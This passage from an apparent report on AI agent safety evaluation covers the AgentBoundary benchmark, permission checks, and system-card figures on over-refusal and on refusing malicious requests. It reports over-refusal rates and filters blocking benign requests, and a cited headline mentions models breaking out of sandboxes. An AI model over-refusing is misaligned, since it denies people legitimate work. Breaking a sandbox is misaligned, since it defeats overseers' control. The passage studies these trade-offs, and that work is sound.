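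The best reply accepts the criticism of the score but rejects the claim about training. The text often shows what the agent is authorized to do. In AgentBoundary, the instruction and the environment contain the facts that make an action allowed or forbidden, and the correction model, which reads only text, improved both completion and safety for most agents. The model's training tasks followed the same design as the test, so some of that gain may not carry over to real work, but the gain is hard to reconcile with the view that there is nothing to learn. The developer also sets the grant in a training environment, so the reward could subtract points whenever auth(a) goes beyond A, just as a gated reward uses a partner label that the agent never sees.

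A permission check also leaves the problem of adversarial partners largely unsolved. Someone who asks an agent to send threats from their own email account has granted all the authority the agent needs. An agent that complies meets the requirement of restraint but fails at resistance, and a program that only compares tool calls with permissions can't detect the failure. The agent still has to judge the request and sometimes refuse it. Two partners with opposite aims can send identical messages with identical permissions, so the trade-off between refusing and helping is not merely an artifact of the score, contrary to what Li and Zhao claim.

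External checks are the better defence when someone can write the permissions down, but Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this well for open-ended tasks. AgentBoundary's safety judge partly measures restraint by inspecting tool calls and their effects, but it may pass an agent that shares a whole folder unless the task's builders marked that as forbidden.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

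System cards, in which companies describe a model's pre-release tests, cover both errors, but their summaries often compare the model with the company's earlier ones instead of giving rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model rarely over-refused benign requests and that its rate of harmless replies to single prompts was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without production safeguards, it had the highest rate of helping with dual-use and benign security tasks among the models compared, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests, but over-refused more. Both results look like movement along a trade-off curve, but confirming this would require results at several settings for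 each model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest release, from November 2026, as one model with two sets of safeguards. The safeguards on Fable are stricter for cybersecurity and biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's were in cybersecurity.

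A 55% reduction does not establish the over-refusal rate. It could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.9%, or from 0.02% to 0.009%, and it does not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 acknowledges that its filters would block some benign requests as a precaution. A block differs from a refusal because an older Claude model answers instead. A benign partner may still get what they need, so counting every block as a failed request would understate GCR.

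OpenAI's main safety measure for GPT-5.6 counts any refusal as a pass, so it has to be read alongside a separate measure of over-refusal. Anthropic's harmless-reply rate has the same limitation. The two measures aren't comparable, because each company writes its own prompts, sets its own policy on what counts as harmful and chooses which earlier models to compare with. If one company's prompts are harder, its model will look less safe even if both models behave the same way.

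Results also depend on the model's configuration. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. Comparing companies' models would therefore require using the same prompts and graders and stating which filters and instructions were switched on.

AgentBoundary comes closer because it gives both companies' models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 40.4% of the hard-benign tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 28.7%, a gap far too large to be due to chance with 1,000 tasks. On covert-malicious tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 99.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore failed about one task and GPT-5.5 about five, too few to show that either model is safer.
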